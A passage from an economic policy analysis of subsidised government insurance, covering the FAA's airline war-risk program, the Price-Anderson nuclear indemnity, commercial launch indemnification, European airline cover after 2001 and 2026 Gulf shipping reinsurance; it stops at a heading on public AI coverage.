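The FAA collected about $163 million in war-risk premiums in fiscal year 2013. That was more than 13 times what the 14 largest carriers had paid private insurers before the 2001 attacks, but less than a quarter of what insurers asked the same carriers to pay afterward. American airlines carried roughly 740 million passengers in 2013, so the cover cost about 22 cents per passenger.

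Whether $163 million a year was enough depends on how often large losses occur. Premiums at that rate would take about 34 years to cover the $5.6 billion, adjusted for inflation, in aviation losses from the 2001 attacks. They would therefore have covered the expected loss if such an attack came once in 34 years and there were no other losses. The table repeats the calculation for two other losses and adds the risk loads used earlier for catastrophe bonds (160 percent) and for private disaster deals in 2002 (400 percent).

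| Loss to the government | Years of premiums needed, no risk load | With a 160 percent load | With a 400 percent load |
|---|---|---|---|
| One airline's average policy limit, $1.5 billion | 9 | 25 | 47 |
| A repeat of the 2001 aviation losses, $5.6 billion | 34 | 89 | 172 |
| An attack with $20 billion of third-party liability | 123 | 319 | 613 |

The table includes a $20 billion row because the 2001 figure is probably a poor guide to what a second attack of that kind would have cost the treasury. Gron and Sykes put the insurance claims from the destruction of the World Trade Center at $40 billion or more. The airlines' share was much smaller, partly because Congress had limited their liability to the insurance they carried. After September 22, 2001, the government would have owed any liability above $100 million, with no ceiling, if the secretary certified the airline as a victim. The row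 assumes that courts would have held the airlines liable for half of $40 billion, though the courts might have assigned them far less, or nothing.

### Whether the premiums were too low

By mid-2014 the FAA had paid a little over $10 million on three incidents, but claims this low were likely even if premiums were too low. If attacks on the scale of 2001 came once in 34 years on average, the chance of none in just under 13 years would be about two in three. If they came twice as often, so that premiums covered only half of the expected loss, the chance would still be close to one in two.

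The claims are little help in estimating large losses. About 95 percent of the money was paid for one incident in July 2012, when a SkyWest employee wanted in connection with a homicide took an unattended plane at night, drove it through a fence and into a terminal building, then killed himself. FAA officials at first thought that the policy did not cover the damage, but government lawyers concluded that it did because the policy listed unauthorized control of an aircraft.

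Another claim, for $205,600, followed the attempted bombing of a Northwest Airlines flight with some 290 people aboard on Christmas Day 2009, when the bomb failed to explode properly. Liability claims from the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, Scotland, were on course in 1994 to reach about $470 million, excluding the plane. A similar outcome in 2009 would have used up nearly three years of premiums. An insurer setting a price would give that near miss much more weight than a $205,600 loss.

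The FAA, which ran the program, thought the cap had left premiums too low to cover the risk. Its judgment deserves some weight, but it told the Congressional Research Service this in 2014, when the administration wanted to shrink the program. The service's account of the FAA's view includes no figure for the shortfall.

The closest thing to an official estimate appeared in letters the transportation secretary sent to Congress in March 2014, which put the budget cost of extending the program at more than $1 billion over ten years. If that is the amount by which expected claims would exceed premiums, the strict subsidy was at least $100 million a year. Expected claims would then have been at least $263 million a year, equivalent to one $5.6 billion loss about every 21 years. That rate looks high for attacks as destructive as those of 2001, though bombings of single aircraft would account for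 some of the expected claims.

Comparing the program's premiums with market prices is another test for underpricing, at least in the wide sense. In 2013 the airlines' trade association said that ending the program could cost its members hundreds of millions of dollars. The association had reason to exaggerate, but it is unlikely to have objected so strongly if private insurers had been offering the same cover at the same price. By the summer of 2014, however, private prices had fallen and 16 carriers had moved to private insurers. For losses that private insurers would cover, the gap between the program's premiums and private prices seems to have been wide in 2002 and narrow or absent by 2014.

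On this evidence, the airlines almost certainly paid less than the expected loss plus a private risk load in the first years after the cap. The case that they paid less than the expected loss alone is weaker, because it depends on how often attacks like those of 2001 should be expected. The free promise above $100 million strengthens that case, since even a small chance of a very large bill adds to the expected loss.

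The administration's budgets for fiscal 2012 and 2013 proposed a deductible under which airlines would bear the first $150 million of a loss. With that deductible, none of the three claims would have cost the government anything. But even if it had applied separately to each of the four planes hijacked in 2001, it would have cut a $5.6 billion bill by only about a tenth. Its main use would have been to give airlines a financial reason to prevent smaller losses, including the theft of a parked plane.

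### Keeping airlines flying

The nuclear indemnity of 1957 was meant to bring firms into an industry that barely existed. The airlines of 2001 already had planes, customers and a long claims record, and they had lost their cover because of an attack on the country. The argument that early firms teach later ones therefore does not apply to them. Congress also tied the limit to existing customers. The cap applied to policies in force in November 2002 and was set at twice the premium paid that June, so the formula could not be used for an airline founded in 2005.

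The better argument for public cover was that a grounded fleet would hurt passengers, shippers and airport towns as well as the airlines' owners, which justified acting quickly. But even at the insurers' highest price, liability cover cost $1.25 per boarding, or $5 for a round trip with one change of planes each way. The $707 million yearly increase for the 14 largest carriers was about an eighth of the $5.6 billion in business losses they claimed for the last months of 2001 (a separate figure from the insured aviation losses, which were also $5.6 billion). Weak demand made it hard for airlines to raise fares, and some might have struggled to pay, but finding enough cover looks like a more serious problem than paying for it.

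Gron and Sykes explain why insurance becomes scarce after a disaster and later recovers. Insurers pay large claims out of their own capital, and raising more is expensive because investors cannot easily tell an insurer with good new business from one hiding further losses. With less capital, insurers can support fewer policies, so prices jump and some cover disappears. High profits on the policies they still sell then rebuild their capital and end the shortage.

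They used this to argue tentatively against public terrorism insurance in general. They thought the government rarely prices risk as a private insurer would, especially when organized policyholders want more cover for less money. They preferred that lenders and borrowers rewrite their contracts and that the government offer aid after a catastrophe. They also expected public programs to arrive too late to relieve a temporary shortage of cover.

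The airline case fits only part of this argument. Federal cover was available within two weeks, soon enough to help, and airlines could hardly have renegotiated their loans and leases with many owners on seven days' notice. The cap of November 2002 is a better example of what Gron and Sykes feared, because it came after insurers had begun to return. A government that wanted only to bridge the shortage could have charged its best estimate of the expected loss and raised the premium each year until private cover was cheaper.

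Military transport gives the government another reason to keep airlines in business. Airlines commit planes to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which the Defense Department can call on in an emergency. In the 1990s the FAA estimated that buying the same capacity would cost from $17 billion to more than $50 billion. After the Gulf conflict the number of long-range passenger planes in the reserve fell from 252 to 158. FAA officials said airlines gave the insurance fund's low balance as an important reason, because a large claim might have gone unpaid for months. To address this, Congress in 1996 let the Defense Department use its operating budget to reimburse the FAA within 30 days, but it did not lower premiums on commercial flights.

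## Why temporary cheap coverage is renewed and what ends it

Congress set an end date for both programs. The nuclear indemnity of 1957 covered only licenses issued in the next ten years, and the airline insurance that Congress expanded in 2002 was due to end at the close of 2003. Congress has since extended the nuclear law five times, most recently to 2065. It kept renewing the airline program for eleven years, then let it lapse in December 2014. Claims under both programs had been small, and both had customers who lobbied to keep them. The clearest difference is that private insurers returned to the airline market, while nobody has offered to insure reactor owners against a catastrophe.

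### How the federal nuclear indemnity shrank

The draft report to Congress by Arceneaux and colleagues lists every amendment up to 2005. As NRC chairman, Hanson (2021) approved the draft in *Policy Issue Notation Vote Response Sheet*. The table gives the main extensions and adds the one from 2024.

| Year | New end date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | August 1977 | The federal share falls by a dollar for each dollar of private insurance above $60 million |
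| 1975 | August 1987 | After a large accident, owners pay up to $5 million for each of their reactors |
| 1988 | August 2002 | That payment rises to $63 million |
| 2005 | December 2025 | That payment rises to $95.8 million and then follows inflation |
| 2024 | December 2065 | Federal contractors' indemnity for accidents abroad rises from $500 million to $2 billion |

The 1965 change kept the total available to victims at $560 million, so any new private insurance reduced the government's share without giving victims more. A separate amendment in 1966 helped victims by requiring companies to give up certain legal defenses after a release that the government classed as extraordinary. A claimant would then need to prove only an injury, its cost and its link to the radioactive material, whereas many states at the time might have also required proof that the company was at fault.

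Congress passed the next extension in 1974, but President Gerald Ford vetoed it because one clause let Congress stop the law from taking effect. He approved of the rest, and a revised version became law in December 1975. It introduced the retrospective premium for large reactors. The indemnity for these reactors effectively ended in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th:

80 reactors × $5 million + $160 million of private insurance = $560 million

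Inflation did much to end the government's liability for a severe nuclear accident. According to the draft report, the $560 million liability limit was worth about $5 billion in 2019 dollars in 1957, but only $1.48 billion in 1982. If Congress had raised the limit in line with prices, it would have reached about $1.9 billion by 1982, and the government would still have owed up to $1.3 billion after a severe accident.

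The 1988 extension took longer. Congress began work in 1983, and five committees approved bills, but the House did not pass one until July 1987, just before the old authority expired. President Ronald Reagan signed the final version in August 1988. It kept a limit on the industry's liability but raised it from about $715 million to about $7.3 billion, according to Brown.

The official reasons for the law changed over time. In 1957 it was meant to help start an industry. By 1987 the Senate Energy Committee argued that without it victims would receive slower, less predictable and possibly inadequate compensation. In 2005 the same committee called renewal critical for "protection of consumers as well as stability in the industry." Protecting victims is a good reason for compulsory insurance, a shared fund and simpler claims. It is a weaker reason for the cap, because Congress could keep all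 three and still make the owner liable for the remaining damage. But each extension put the cap in the same law as the benefits for victims, so a legislator who voted against one also voted against the other.

Companies also argued for a limit on liability each time. The draft report cites testimony from General Electric in 1957, an electric utilities' association in 1965, several industry groups in 1985 and the Nuclear Energy Institute in 2005, all supporting the view that companies would probably stay out of nuclear power without one.

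The pressure to renew was strongest for contractors at federal nuclear sites. When the law expired in August 2002, existing power plants kept their protection, as in 1987, but the contractors usually work under contracts of up to five years and soon needed new agreements. Within four months, Congress restored the Energy Department's authority to protect them. The NRC's authority to cover new power plants lapsed twice, for more than two years in total, before the 2005 extension.

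### What the industry owes today and who pays the rest

Each nuclear plant site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that the industry's insurance pool sells for one site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*. If an accident does more damage, each owner owes up to $158 million for every large reactor it runs, plus a 5 percent surcharge if that is not enough. The Congressional Research Service calculated in February 2025 that, with 95 reactors taking part, the limit is about $16.3 billion per accident. The law expires on December 31, 2065, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission fact sheet.

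Victims would receive this money over more than six years, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. The pool also shrinks when reactors close. The number of reactors in the country fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020, a drop that removes about $2.7 billion from the limit at today's rates. An analysis in the draft report found that owners in a sample could afford at most $20 million to $50 million a year. The present maximum is near the bottom of that range, which helps explain why Congress has not raised it.

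If damages exceed the limit, the law requires Congress to act. In 1975 Congress committed itself to reviewing any such accident and taking "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" to protect the public. In 1988 it made "full and prompt compensation" the goal, set up a procedure for preparing compensation plans, and created a presidential commission to study how to pay victims in full, which reported in 1990. The law still provides no source of money, and a future Congress could vote for much less than full compensation. Plant owners' studies for license renewals put the off-site cost of the worst accident considered at between $6 billion and $57 billion, depending on the plant. The highest figure would exceed the limit by about $40 billion.

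The old indemnity still applies to reactors with less than 100 megawatts of electrical capacity. Their owners need between $4.5 million and $74 million of private insurance, and the government pays for damage above that until the total reaches $560 million, the same limit as in 1957. NuScale Power, an American developer, has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. Under the rules in force in early 2025, a single policy of up to $74 million would cover all six, the owner would owe no retrospective premiums, and the government would pay for up to $486 million of damage. The six reactors would produce about 1,500 megawatts of heat, so at the 1957 fee of $30 per thousand thermal kilowatts, the plant would pay about $45,000 a year. That covers the expected loss only if a claim for the full $486 million comes no more than once in about 10,800 years.

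Congress eased the insurance terms for somewhat larger modular reactors in 2005. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor, so its owner would owe at most $166 million after an accident elsewhere instead of $996 million. These plants would compete with large reactors, whose owners owe the pool the full amount for each reactor.

### The 2024 extension and foreign competition

In its 2021 report the NRC recommended an extension of only ten years, so that Congress could soon reconsider the law in light of new reactor designs and plant closures. The law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), called 20 years the typical length, though only the 2005 extension had been that long. *Long-term Extension of Price-Anderson Needed to Advance Clean Energy Tech*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's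 main lobbying group, asked for 40 to 50 years or a permanent law, as a signal to investors. Congress extended the law by 40 years.

Congress considered the extension as part of larger bills. In July 2023 the Senate included a 20-year version in the annual defense bill. Beyond Nuclear's *Senate extends nuclear industry's limited liability to catastrophic accidents*, an antinuclear group's statement, complained that there had been no public hearing. A House hearing nine days earlier had touched on the subject, but only as one of many nuclear proposals (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). On February 28, 2024, the House took up a bill with a 40-year extension under a procedure it normally uses for uncontroversial measures, as Congressional Record's *Atomic Energy Advancement Act* (2024) shows. Nuclear News' *Bipartisan support launches pronuclear bill from Congress* (2024) reported the vote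 as 365 to 36. The extension became law that March in a package of six spending bills. A news summary, Society of Environmental Journalists' *Spending Package Would Extend Nuclear Insurance Backstop*, described it as "tucked into" the package.

Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers (2024) raised foreign competition in *Atomic Energy Advancement Act*, arguing that nuclear energy builds strategic relationships abroad, especially "as the influence of China and Russia in this industry grows." But her point was about nuclear energy in general, and the bill she was defending also sped up environmental reviews and cut licensing fees. Representative Frank Pallone supported the same bill because advanced reactors could help against climate change. Senators Tom Carper and Shelley Moore Capito defended the extension itself, saying that the law had provided the certainty needed to expand carbon-free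 power (American Nuclear Society, *Congress votes on Price-Anderson Act extension*).

The law made one change based on a foreign comparison, to the indemnity for federal contractors working abroad. The Department of Energy's *Price Anderson Act Report to Congress* had recommended continuing and expanding the department's indemnity. The American Nuclear Society explains that raising the indemnity abroad to $2 billion brought it into line with the roughly $1.75 billion that European treaties require. The increase protects foreign victims about as well as European law does, but it does not lower costs for American reactor owners competing with Chinese or Russian ones. Rivalry with China and Russia may have won votes for the wider nuclear bill, but there is little sign that it shaped the cap.

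### How the airline program ended

Congress renewed the airline program for much shorter periods, often in yearly spending bills, and kept the 2002 limit on premiums each time. By the early 2010s the administration was trying to shrink the program. It twice proposed a $150 million deductible. Its fiscal 2014 budget instead proposed that private insurers take over another 20 percent of the war-risk market each year from 2015, leaving the FAA with 20 percent by 2018.

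The airlines objected to ending the program. Nicholas Calio, president of their trade association, Airlines for America, said that doing so would threaten the industry's economic viability, leave airlines with inadequate protection and lead to further cuts in service. The association asked Congress to extend the program unchanged for three years. A 2012 European Union study gave some support to the concern about protection, finding that insurers readily covered planes and passengers against terrorism but limited their cover for damage on the ground. But the FAA said that private insurers already sold war-risk cover to the vast majority of the world's airlines and were willing to sell it to American ones.

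On March 31, 2014, the transportation secretary sent Congress a different plan. The FAA would permanently insure airlines against nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological attacks, which private insurers did not cover. If private insurers canceled coverage widely, as in 2001, the FAA could offer full war-risk insurance for 90 days. The airlines would buy all other coverage privately.

Many of them didn't wait for Congress. Between April and August 2014, 17 of the 44 insured carriers canceled their federal policies and bought private ones, while private insurers were offering more cover at lower prices. The Congressional Research Service reports how much of the program went with them:

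| | January 2014 | August 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Insured carriers | 44 | 27 |
| Share of American airlines' passenger traffic | 99 percent | About 4 percent |
| Maximum federal exposure per event | $68 billion | $31 billion |
| Yearly premiums | $163 million (fiscal 2013) | $18 million (forecast for fiscal 2015) |

The airlines that left accounted for nearly all the traffic and about nine-tenths of the premiums. The administration had proposed a four-year transition, but most of the market moved in five months. The obvious reason is that private coverage was cheaper, though the secretary's plan may also have led airlines that expected the program to end to find another insurer early.

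Malaysia Airlines lost one airliner over the Indian Ocean in March 2014, and another was shot down over Ukraine in July. Fighters also damaged aircraft at airports in Karachi and Tripoli that summer. Some insurers reportedly expected war-risk premiums to triple, the biggest jump since 2001, while others thought it too early to say. Congress still ended the federal sale of war-risk policies, as the Transportation Department had proposed, and the authority expired on December 11, 2014, according to the FAA's *Supporting Statement A Aviation Insurance*. The FAA says airlines can now buy the cover commercially, but it gives no prices.

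Two parts of the program remain. The FAA still insures flights for the Defense Department without charging a premium. About 30 airlines take part, and the authority runs to September 2028. The FAA can also replace canceled private policies for 90 days, under authority with no end date. It describes this coverage as a stopgap for a nuclear detonation or a war between superpowers. Airlines that still could not find insurance after 90 days would have to ask Congress for help, as they did in 2001.

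### Why one program ended and the other did not

A common explanation for why such programs survive is that a few companies gain a lot while all taxpayers share the cost and rarely notice it. This fits the nuclear law well, and it fits the airline program until 2014. When Calio spoke for the airlines, they bought almost all their war-risk cover from the government. A year later, most of the industry was buying it elsewhere. His association issued no specific public statement on the March 2014 plan, which suggests its members no longer had much to lose.

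Budget accounting also favors renewal. The nuclear cap costs the treasury nothing in a year without a disaster, and the draft report describes the law's cost to the public as negligible. The airline program looked even better in the cash accounts because its premiums counted as income. Ending it in 2013 would have cost the government $163 million a year in receipts. By late 2014 that annual loss had fallen to about $18 million, and the secretary had publicly estimated that renewal would cost more than $1 billion over ten years.

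The lack of a large claim is a weaker explanation for renewal. The airline program ended without having paid one. At Three Mile Island, private insurers paid all the claims, so the accident never tested the federal promise. Fukushima did more than $200 billion of damage, over ten times the American liability limit, and the NRC responded with new safety requirements. It still advised Congress to keep the law and repeal none of its provisions. The accident was not enough to make Congress reconsider the cap, at least when it happened abroad.

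Whether private insurers return explains the outcomes better. By 2014 airlines could compare the government's price with a private one and leave the program, which reactor owners still cannot do. The private insurance available for one reactor site has risen from $60 million in 1957, when Congress passed the law, to $500 million. But $60 million in 1957 was worth about $535 million in 2019 dollars, so private cover has not grown in real terms. Some of this may reflect how much insurers are willing to risk, but the liability cap also removes any reason for owners to ask for more cover, so there is no demand for the private insurance that might replace it.

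Insurers' interests also affect whether temporary coverage is renewed. The airline program competed with them, and the insurer AIG wanted the FAA out of the market as early as February 2002. Federal terrorism insurance for other businesses, which also began in 2002, works through private insurers and pays most of their losses after a large attack. Congress gave it three years, expecting insurers to be ready to cover terrorism alone by then. They said they were not, and Congress renewed it in 2005 and 2007 with a smaller government share. In 2014 the insurance industry was asking for another extension. Nuclear insurers are in a similar position, since they sell the first layer of coverage while the cap and the owners' shared payments deal with catastrophic losses above it. The draft report says they consider the nuclear law effective.

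When the airline authority expired, the remaining customers lost their federal policies, so Congress had to decide every few years whether the whole industry still needed them. But existing reactors kept their protection when the nuclear law lapsed. Even if Congress had let that law expire for good in 2025, the liability cap would have lasted as long as the reactors it already covered.

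## Other strategic industries: rocket launches, European airlines and Gulf shipping

If foreign rivalry or war reliably led governments to underprice insurance, it should have done so in other industries too. American rocket companies have long competed with state-backed foreign launchers. European airlines lost their war-risk cover in the same weeks as American airlines. In 2026 a war with Iran stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and within days President Trump promised shipowners insurance at a low price. Of the three industries, only rocket launch has kept free public cover, and the expected cost of that cover may be very small.

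### Rocket launches

A rocket that goes off course can fall on people uninvolved in the launch. Treaties of 1967 and 1972 make the launching country liable for damage its space objects do to other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) cites the treaties as one reason Congress divided liability for private launches between companies and the government in 1988. The US government would have owed foreign governments for some accidents even without promising the companies anything. Congress also wanted to help a new industry emerge, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification*.

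The 1988 law splits damage to outsiders into three layers. The launch company must insure the first, up to an amount the FAA calculates for each launch, with a maximum of $500 million. The government pays for the next $1.5 billion and charges the company no premium for this coverage. The $1.5 billion figure rises with inflation and had reached about $2.7 billion by 2012. Beyond that, the company is liable again, with no legal limit.

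The government owes nothing, however, unless Congress provides the money. GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) reports that some insurers nevertheless said they expected the government to pay. Reactor owners had a firmer promise in 1957, because the Atomic Energy Commission could sign indemnity agreements without an appropriation.

Since the companies pay no premium, the subsidy depends on how much of the risk falls above the first layer. The FAA tries to set that layer high enough that a launch has no more than about 1 chance in 10 million of doing greater damage. In January 2012 the required insurance averaged $99 million and ranged from $23 million to $267 million. If the FAA's odds are right and every larger accident uses up the whole federal layer, the expected cost to the government is:

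$2.7 billion × 1/10,000,000 = $270 a launch

American companies made 154 launches in 2024. At $270 each, the government's promise would cost about $42,000 a year.

GAO doubted the FAA's method. The FAA multiplied the expected number of deaths and injuries by $3 million, a figure it had not changed since 1988, and added a flat 50 percent for property damage. On that formula, a requirement of $99 million corresponds to 22 casualties. Congress had indexed the government's layer of coverage to inflation, and that layer had grown by 80 percent. If the FAA had raised its casualty figure at the same rate, to $5.4 million, the average company would have needed about $178 million of insurance, so the government was in effect covering the difference for free.

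The FAA replied that its method was conservative and that its own tests of alternatives had produced lower requirements, but it had not documented those tests. Experts disagreed about whether anyone could model launch accidents credibly. One thought nobody had built such models because the government's free cover removed the need for them.

The subsidy would be modest even if an accident that used up the federal layer were a thousand times as likely as the FAA's threshold implies. The expected cost would then be $270,000 a launch, or $1.35 million with the 400 percent risk load used earlier for private disaster deals.

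### The argument from foreign launchers

Other governments have promised their launch companies more. GAO compared the terms in 2012:

| Country | Damage at which government cover begins | Limit on government cover |
|---|---|---|
| China | $100 million | None |
| France | 60 million euros, then about $75 million | None |
| Russia | $80 million or $300 million, depending on the rocket | None |
| United States | $99 million on average | About $2.7 billion |

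Congress has kept its limit on government cover since 1988, which suggests that rivalry does not drive governments to match each other's terms. Removing the limit would be worth little to an American company, which is exposed only above about $2.8 billion. The FAA estimates that an accident that large would happen less than once in 10 million launches. As of 2012, no commercial launch anywhere had caused a claim large enough to reach a government's layer of cover.

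Companies have cited foreign competition mainly to argue for keeping the federal layer of coverage. When Congress extended it for a fourth time, in 2004, Satellite Today's *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* quoted a defense of the bill as necessary "in face of very stiff competition." SpacePolicyOnline's *Industry Wants Third Party Launch Indemnification Made Permanent* covered a 2012 hearing. There Alfers, an executive at the satellite company DigitalGlobe, which buys launches, said that American prices were 35 to 40 percent above foreign ones. She warned that the cost of extra insurance could be the tipping point. Another industry witness asked Congress to abolish the expiry date or at least move it much further off.

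Alfers's own purchase weakens her argument. SpaceNews reported that DigitalGlobe had just chosen the American Atlas 5 to launch its WorldView-3 satellite because of the rocket's reliability record, although foreign bids were far lower. A customer that pays that much more for reliability would not obviously leave over a slightly higher insurance bill.

Insurers told GAO that liability cover cost about 1 percent or less of the amount insured, and that they could generally offer $500 million per launch. At 1 percent, a company that raised its cover from $100 million to $500 million would pay about $4 million more. If the American rocket cost $100 million, a foreign bid 35 to 40 percent lower would save the customer roughly ten times as much.

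This leaves out coverage between $500 million and the federal limit, which most insurers would not sell at a price launch companies could afford. Without the indemnity, a company would bear that risk with its own assets, which some managers might refuse to do at any price. A large accident could also shrink the private market quickly. GAO concluded that the effect of ending the indemnity on American competitiveness was unknown. That was a fair conclusion in 2012, since nobody had tested whether customers would switch.

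Later events further weaken the competitive argument. From 2002 to 2011 American companies conducted about 17 percent of the world's commercial launches, against 43 percent for Russia and 24 percent for France's launch company, and in 2011 they conducted none. In 2024 American companies made nearly 60 percent of all launches worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service, and SpaceX dominated the market. China came second with 68 launches. The 2024 figure includes government launches, but that does not explain so large a change. The indemnity stayed essentially the same throughout, so it did not prevent the slump or cause the recovery.

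Congress has renewed the indemnity anyway. In the early 2010s it usually did so for a year at a time, as Resources' *Space Launch Risk Redux* describes. A 2015 law moved the end date to September 2025, and the annual defense bill of December 2024 moved it to September 2028, according to SpaceNews. The American launch industry, which once needed help against stronger foreign rivals, now leads the world, but its companies still pay nothing for the indemnity. The Congressional Research Service notes that they may make the same argument, that higher costs could hurt American competitiveness, against a proposed fee to fund the FAA's launch office.

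### European airlines after September 2001

European governments, like the American one, insured their airlines when private insurers canceled war-risk cover in September 2001. The European Commission, which decides what aid member states may give their companies, allowed this for limited periods and set conditions on the price. The governments withdrew their cover in 2002. In November of that year Congress extended the American program and capped its premiums, so European airlines bought cover privately while their American competitors could get federal cover at a limited price.

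Europe thus declined to match an American subsidy that lasted another twelve years. It could do so partly because the amount at stake per passenger was small. The transportation secretary's 2014 estimate would imply that the American program undercharged by $100 million a year in the strict sense, or about 14 cents for each of the 740 million passengers American airlines carried in 2013. A 2012 European Union study, cited by the Congressional Research Service, put the cost of all basic airline insurance worldwide at about 80 cents per passenger. Neither amount would decide which airline a passenger chose for a transatlantic flight.

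The subsidy mattered more at first. In late 2001 insurers were asking $1.25 per passenger boarding for liability cover alone, so an airline that paid much less for a government policy had a real advantage while that price lasted. European governments provided cover during the worst of the shortage and stopped once insurers were selling again.

European governments also faced a constraint that Congress did not, because the Commission could limit their subsidies and no comparable authority could restrain the United States. A French subsidy to Air France would harm German and British airlines as well as American ones, so every member state had a reason to want limits on the others' subsidies.

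In 2004 the European Union took the opposite approach to the federal price ceiling by requiring airlines to buy liability insurance that included war and terrorism and to pay for it themselves. From April 30, 2005, the rule applied to every airline flying within, into or out of EU territory. Aircraft that only flew over had to be insured for damage on the ground. The rule applied to American airlines too, so one that lost both its federal policy and its private cover could not have flown to Europe.

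### Gulf shipping in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and tanker traffic fell by more than 80 percent. Some insurers canceled their policies and offered new ones at much higher prices. *Washington's $40 billion Hormuz insurance fix* (Sellers, 2026) reports figures from the reinsurance broker Howden Re showing that war-risk cover for one passage cost 0.10 to 0.125 percent of a ship's value before the war and 2 to 3 percent by March. For a $100 million tanker, the price rose from at most $125,000 to as much as $3 million.

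On March 3 President Trump ordered the U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) to insure trade through the Gulf "at a very reasonable price," and said that the Navy would escort tankers. The DFC is the successor to the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, whose premiums had covered its claims. The order gave no figure, so lawyers and brokers had to guess what a reasonable price meant. A maritime lawyer quoted in Dyson, Jacobs and Ross (2026) said that if the agency charged prewar rates, it would in effect cap what private insurers could charge.

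Under such a cap, the owner of a $100 million ship would have paid $125,000 per passage for cover that insurers priced at $3 million, a subsidy in the wide sense of about $2.9 million. For 30 such ships a day, the subsidy would have come to $86 million daily, or more than $31 billion a year.

Prewar rates would probably also have been too low in the strict sense. In the autumn, marine insurers were using estimates that missiles or drones would hit 3 to 5 percent of ships in the strait's southern lane, according to *الاتحاد الدولي للتأمين البحري*, a report by Syria's state news agency, SANA. If an average hit destroyed only a tenth of a ship's value, the expected loss on the $100 million tanker would be $300,000 to $500,000 a passage, at least twice the old premium. The estimates may be too high for ships with military protection.

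The administration did not carry out the order in that form. On March 6 the DFC announced that it would reinsure up to about $20 billion of losses "on a rolling basis," and on March 11 that Chubb, a large private insurer, would lead the program. Chubb (2026) said that it would set the prices and terms, issue the policies and manage the claims. In early April six more American insurers joined, including AIG and Berkshire Hathaway. Together with Chubb they added $20 billion, bringing the total to $40 billion (Cueto, *DFC, Chubb expand maritime reinsurance to $40 billion*).

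The private insurers would therefore bear half of the losses on policies whose price Chubb set. This resembles Moss's proposal for disasters and terrorism, under which private insurers set the price and keep a fifth of the risk. Chubb had little reason to sell at a loss, whatever the president had promised. The government could still have lost money if Chubb had misjudged the danger, but no more than its private partners.

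### Why nobody bought the cover

By May the program had sold no policies. Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, explained on an April 22 investor call that ships would have to buy the insurance to join planned naval convoys, and that the convoys had not begun (Schuler 2026, *Chubb Says U.S. Hormuz Insurance Backstop Stalled*). The Navy guided two ships through the strait in early May, but no large operation followed at that point.

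The lack of convoys explains less of the failure as time goes on. In late November, Shorouk News (2026), an Egyptian outlet, relayed a report by the news site Al-Monitor that the DFC had still issued no policies. By then, the American military was helping more than 30 ships a day through the strait. If those ships crossed without DFC insurance, the military cannot have been enforcing Greenberg's condition, and their owners evidently either preferred to insure elsewhere or had no access to the program.

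Shipowners could insure elsewhere because the London market had kept selling. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers there, surveyed its marine war insurers in March and found that 88 percent were still willing to insure ships and more than 90 percent were offering cover for cargo. Its members have an interest in saying that no government program was needed, but shipowners also told reporters that they were keeping crews out of a war zone and that the price of insurance was secondary.

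War-risk cover did run short in one part of the market. Some mutual insurers of shipping liability, known as P&I clubs, sell charterers a policy that includes war risk and depend on outside reinsurers for that cover. Mondaq's *Sovereignty At Sea* explains that those reinsurers withdrew on 72 hours' notice in March, so the clubs had to cancel the cover. The clubs soon arranged replacements at extra cost. This gap was narrower than the one airlines faced in 2001, and private insurers filled it.

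Private capacity then grew without the DFC. In June, *Chubb leads consortium for Hormuz shipping cover* (Hughes 2026) reported that Chubb had launched a group of Lloyd's insurers to offer more cover for the strait. An agreement between the United States and Iran briefly lowered prices that month, but new attacks in July pushed them up again. Some quotes in late July were 7.5 to 10 percent of a ship's value, and by September insurance for a passage cost about 5 percent. London insurers still offered cover in October, when attacks reached their highest level of the war. Lars Lange, who runs the International Union of Marine Insurance, said in November that state guarantees were not essential as long as commercial insurers supplied the market.

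Security pressure had led the US government to offer limited insurance in the Gulf once before, covering the flights it needed but not others. In January 1991 Tower Air, which press reports described as the only American airline still flying from Israel, had government war-risk insurance. After Iraqi missiles struck Israel, the FAA reportedly refused to insure the airline's flights from New York to Tel Aviv. According to the Congressional Research Service, it kept insuring flights in the other direction, on aircraft that had first carried troops and supplies to Saudi Arabia.

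### What the cheap cases have in common

Congress set the price by law in every American case where coverage was cheap. It charged reactors $30 per thousand kilowatts, capped airline premiums at twice their June 2002 level, and charged rocket companies nothing. In Europe and the Gulf, parties with a reason to resist low prices had a say in the terms. The European Commission had to protect airlines in other member states, and Chubb and six other private insurers would together have paid half of every loss.

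This pattern has exceptions. After the hijackings of September 1970, the government set the price of airline cover itself because the law did not fix a rate, and it still charged much less than private insurers probably would have. The Gulf facility is an incomplete test because it sold nothing. Nobody knows what Chubb would have charged, and the administration might have pressed it for a lower price if ships had been ready to sail.

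The customers also differ in their political influence. Reactor owners, airlines and launch companies are American businesses that could lobby Congress for a benefit worth a lot to each of them. Most owners of ships in the Gulf had no such influence. *DFC Reinsurance in the Gulf* (Gliedman and Kosek 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article that describes a market run mostly from London, in which foreign insurers cover foreign ships and cargo. The American companies with the clearest stake in the program's price were insurers, which would gain if it were higher.

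The availability of private insurance does not by itself prevent underpricing. Insurers were already offering airlines cover again when Congress capped the federal price. Private insurance does let customers leave federal cover, as the airlines did in 2014, and shipowners could buy private cover throughout 2026. Rocket companies could buy several hundred million dollars more private cover, but they have no reason to pay for protection that the government gives them free. One broker told GAO in 2012 that no launch company had ever sought more than $500 million.

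## The US-China race as an argument for public AI coverage

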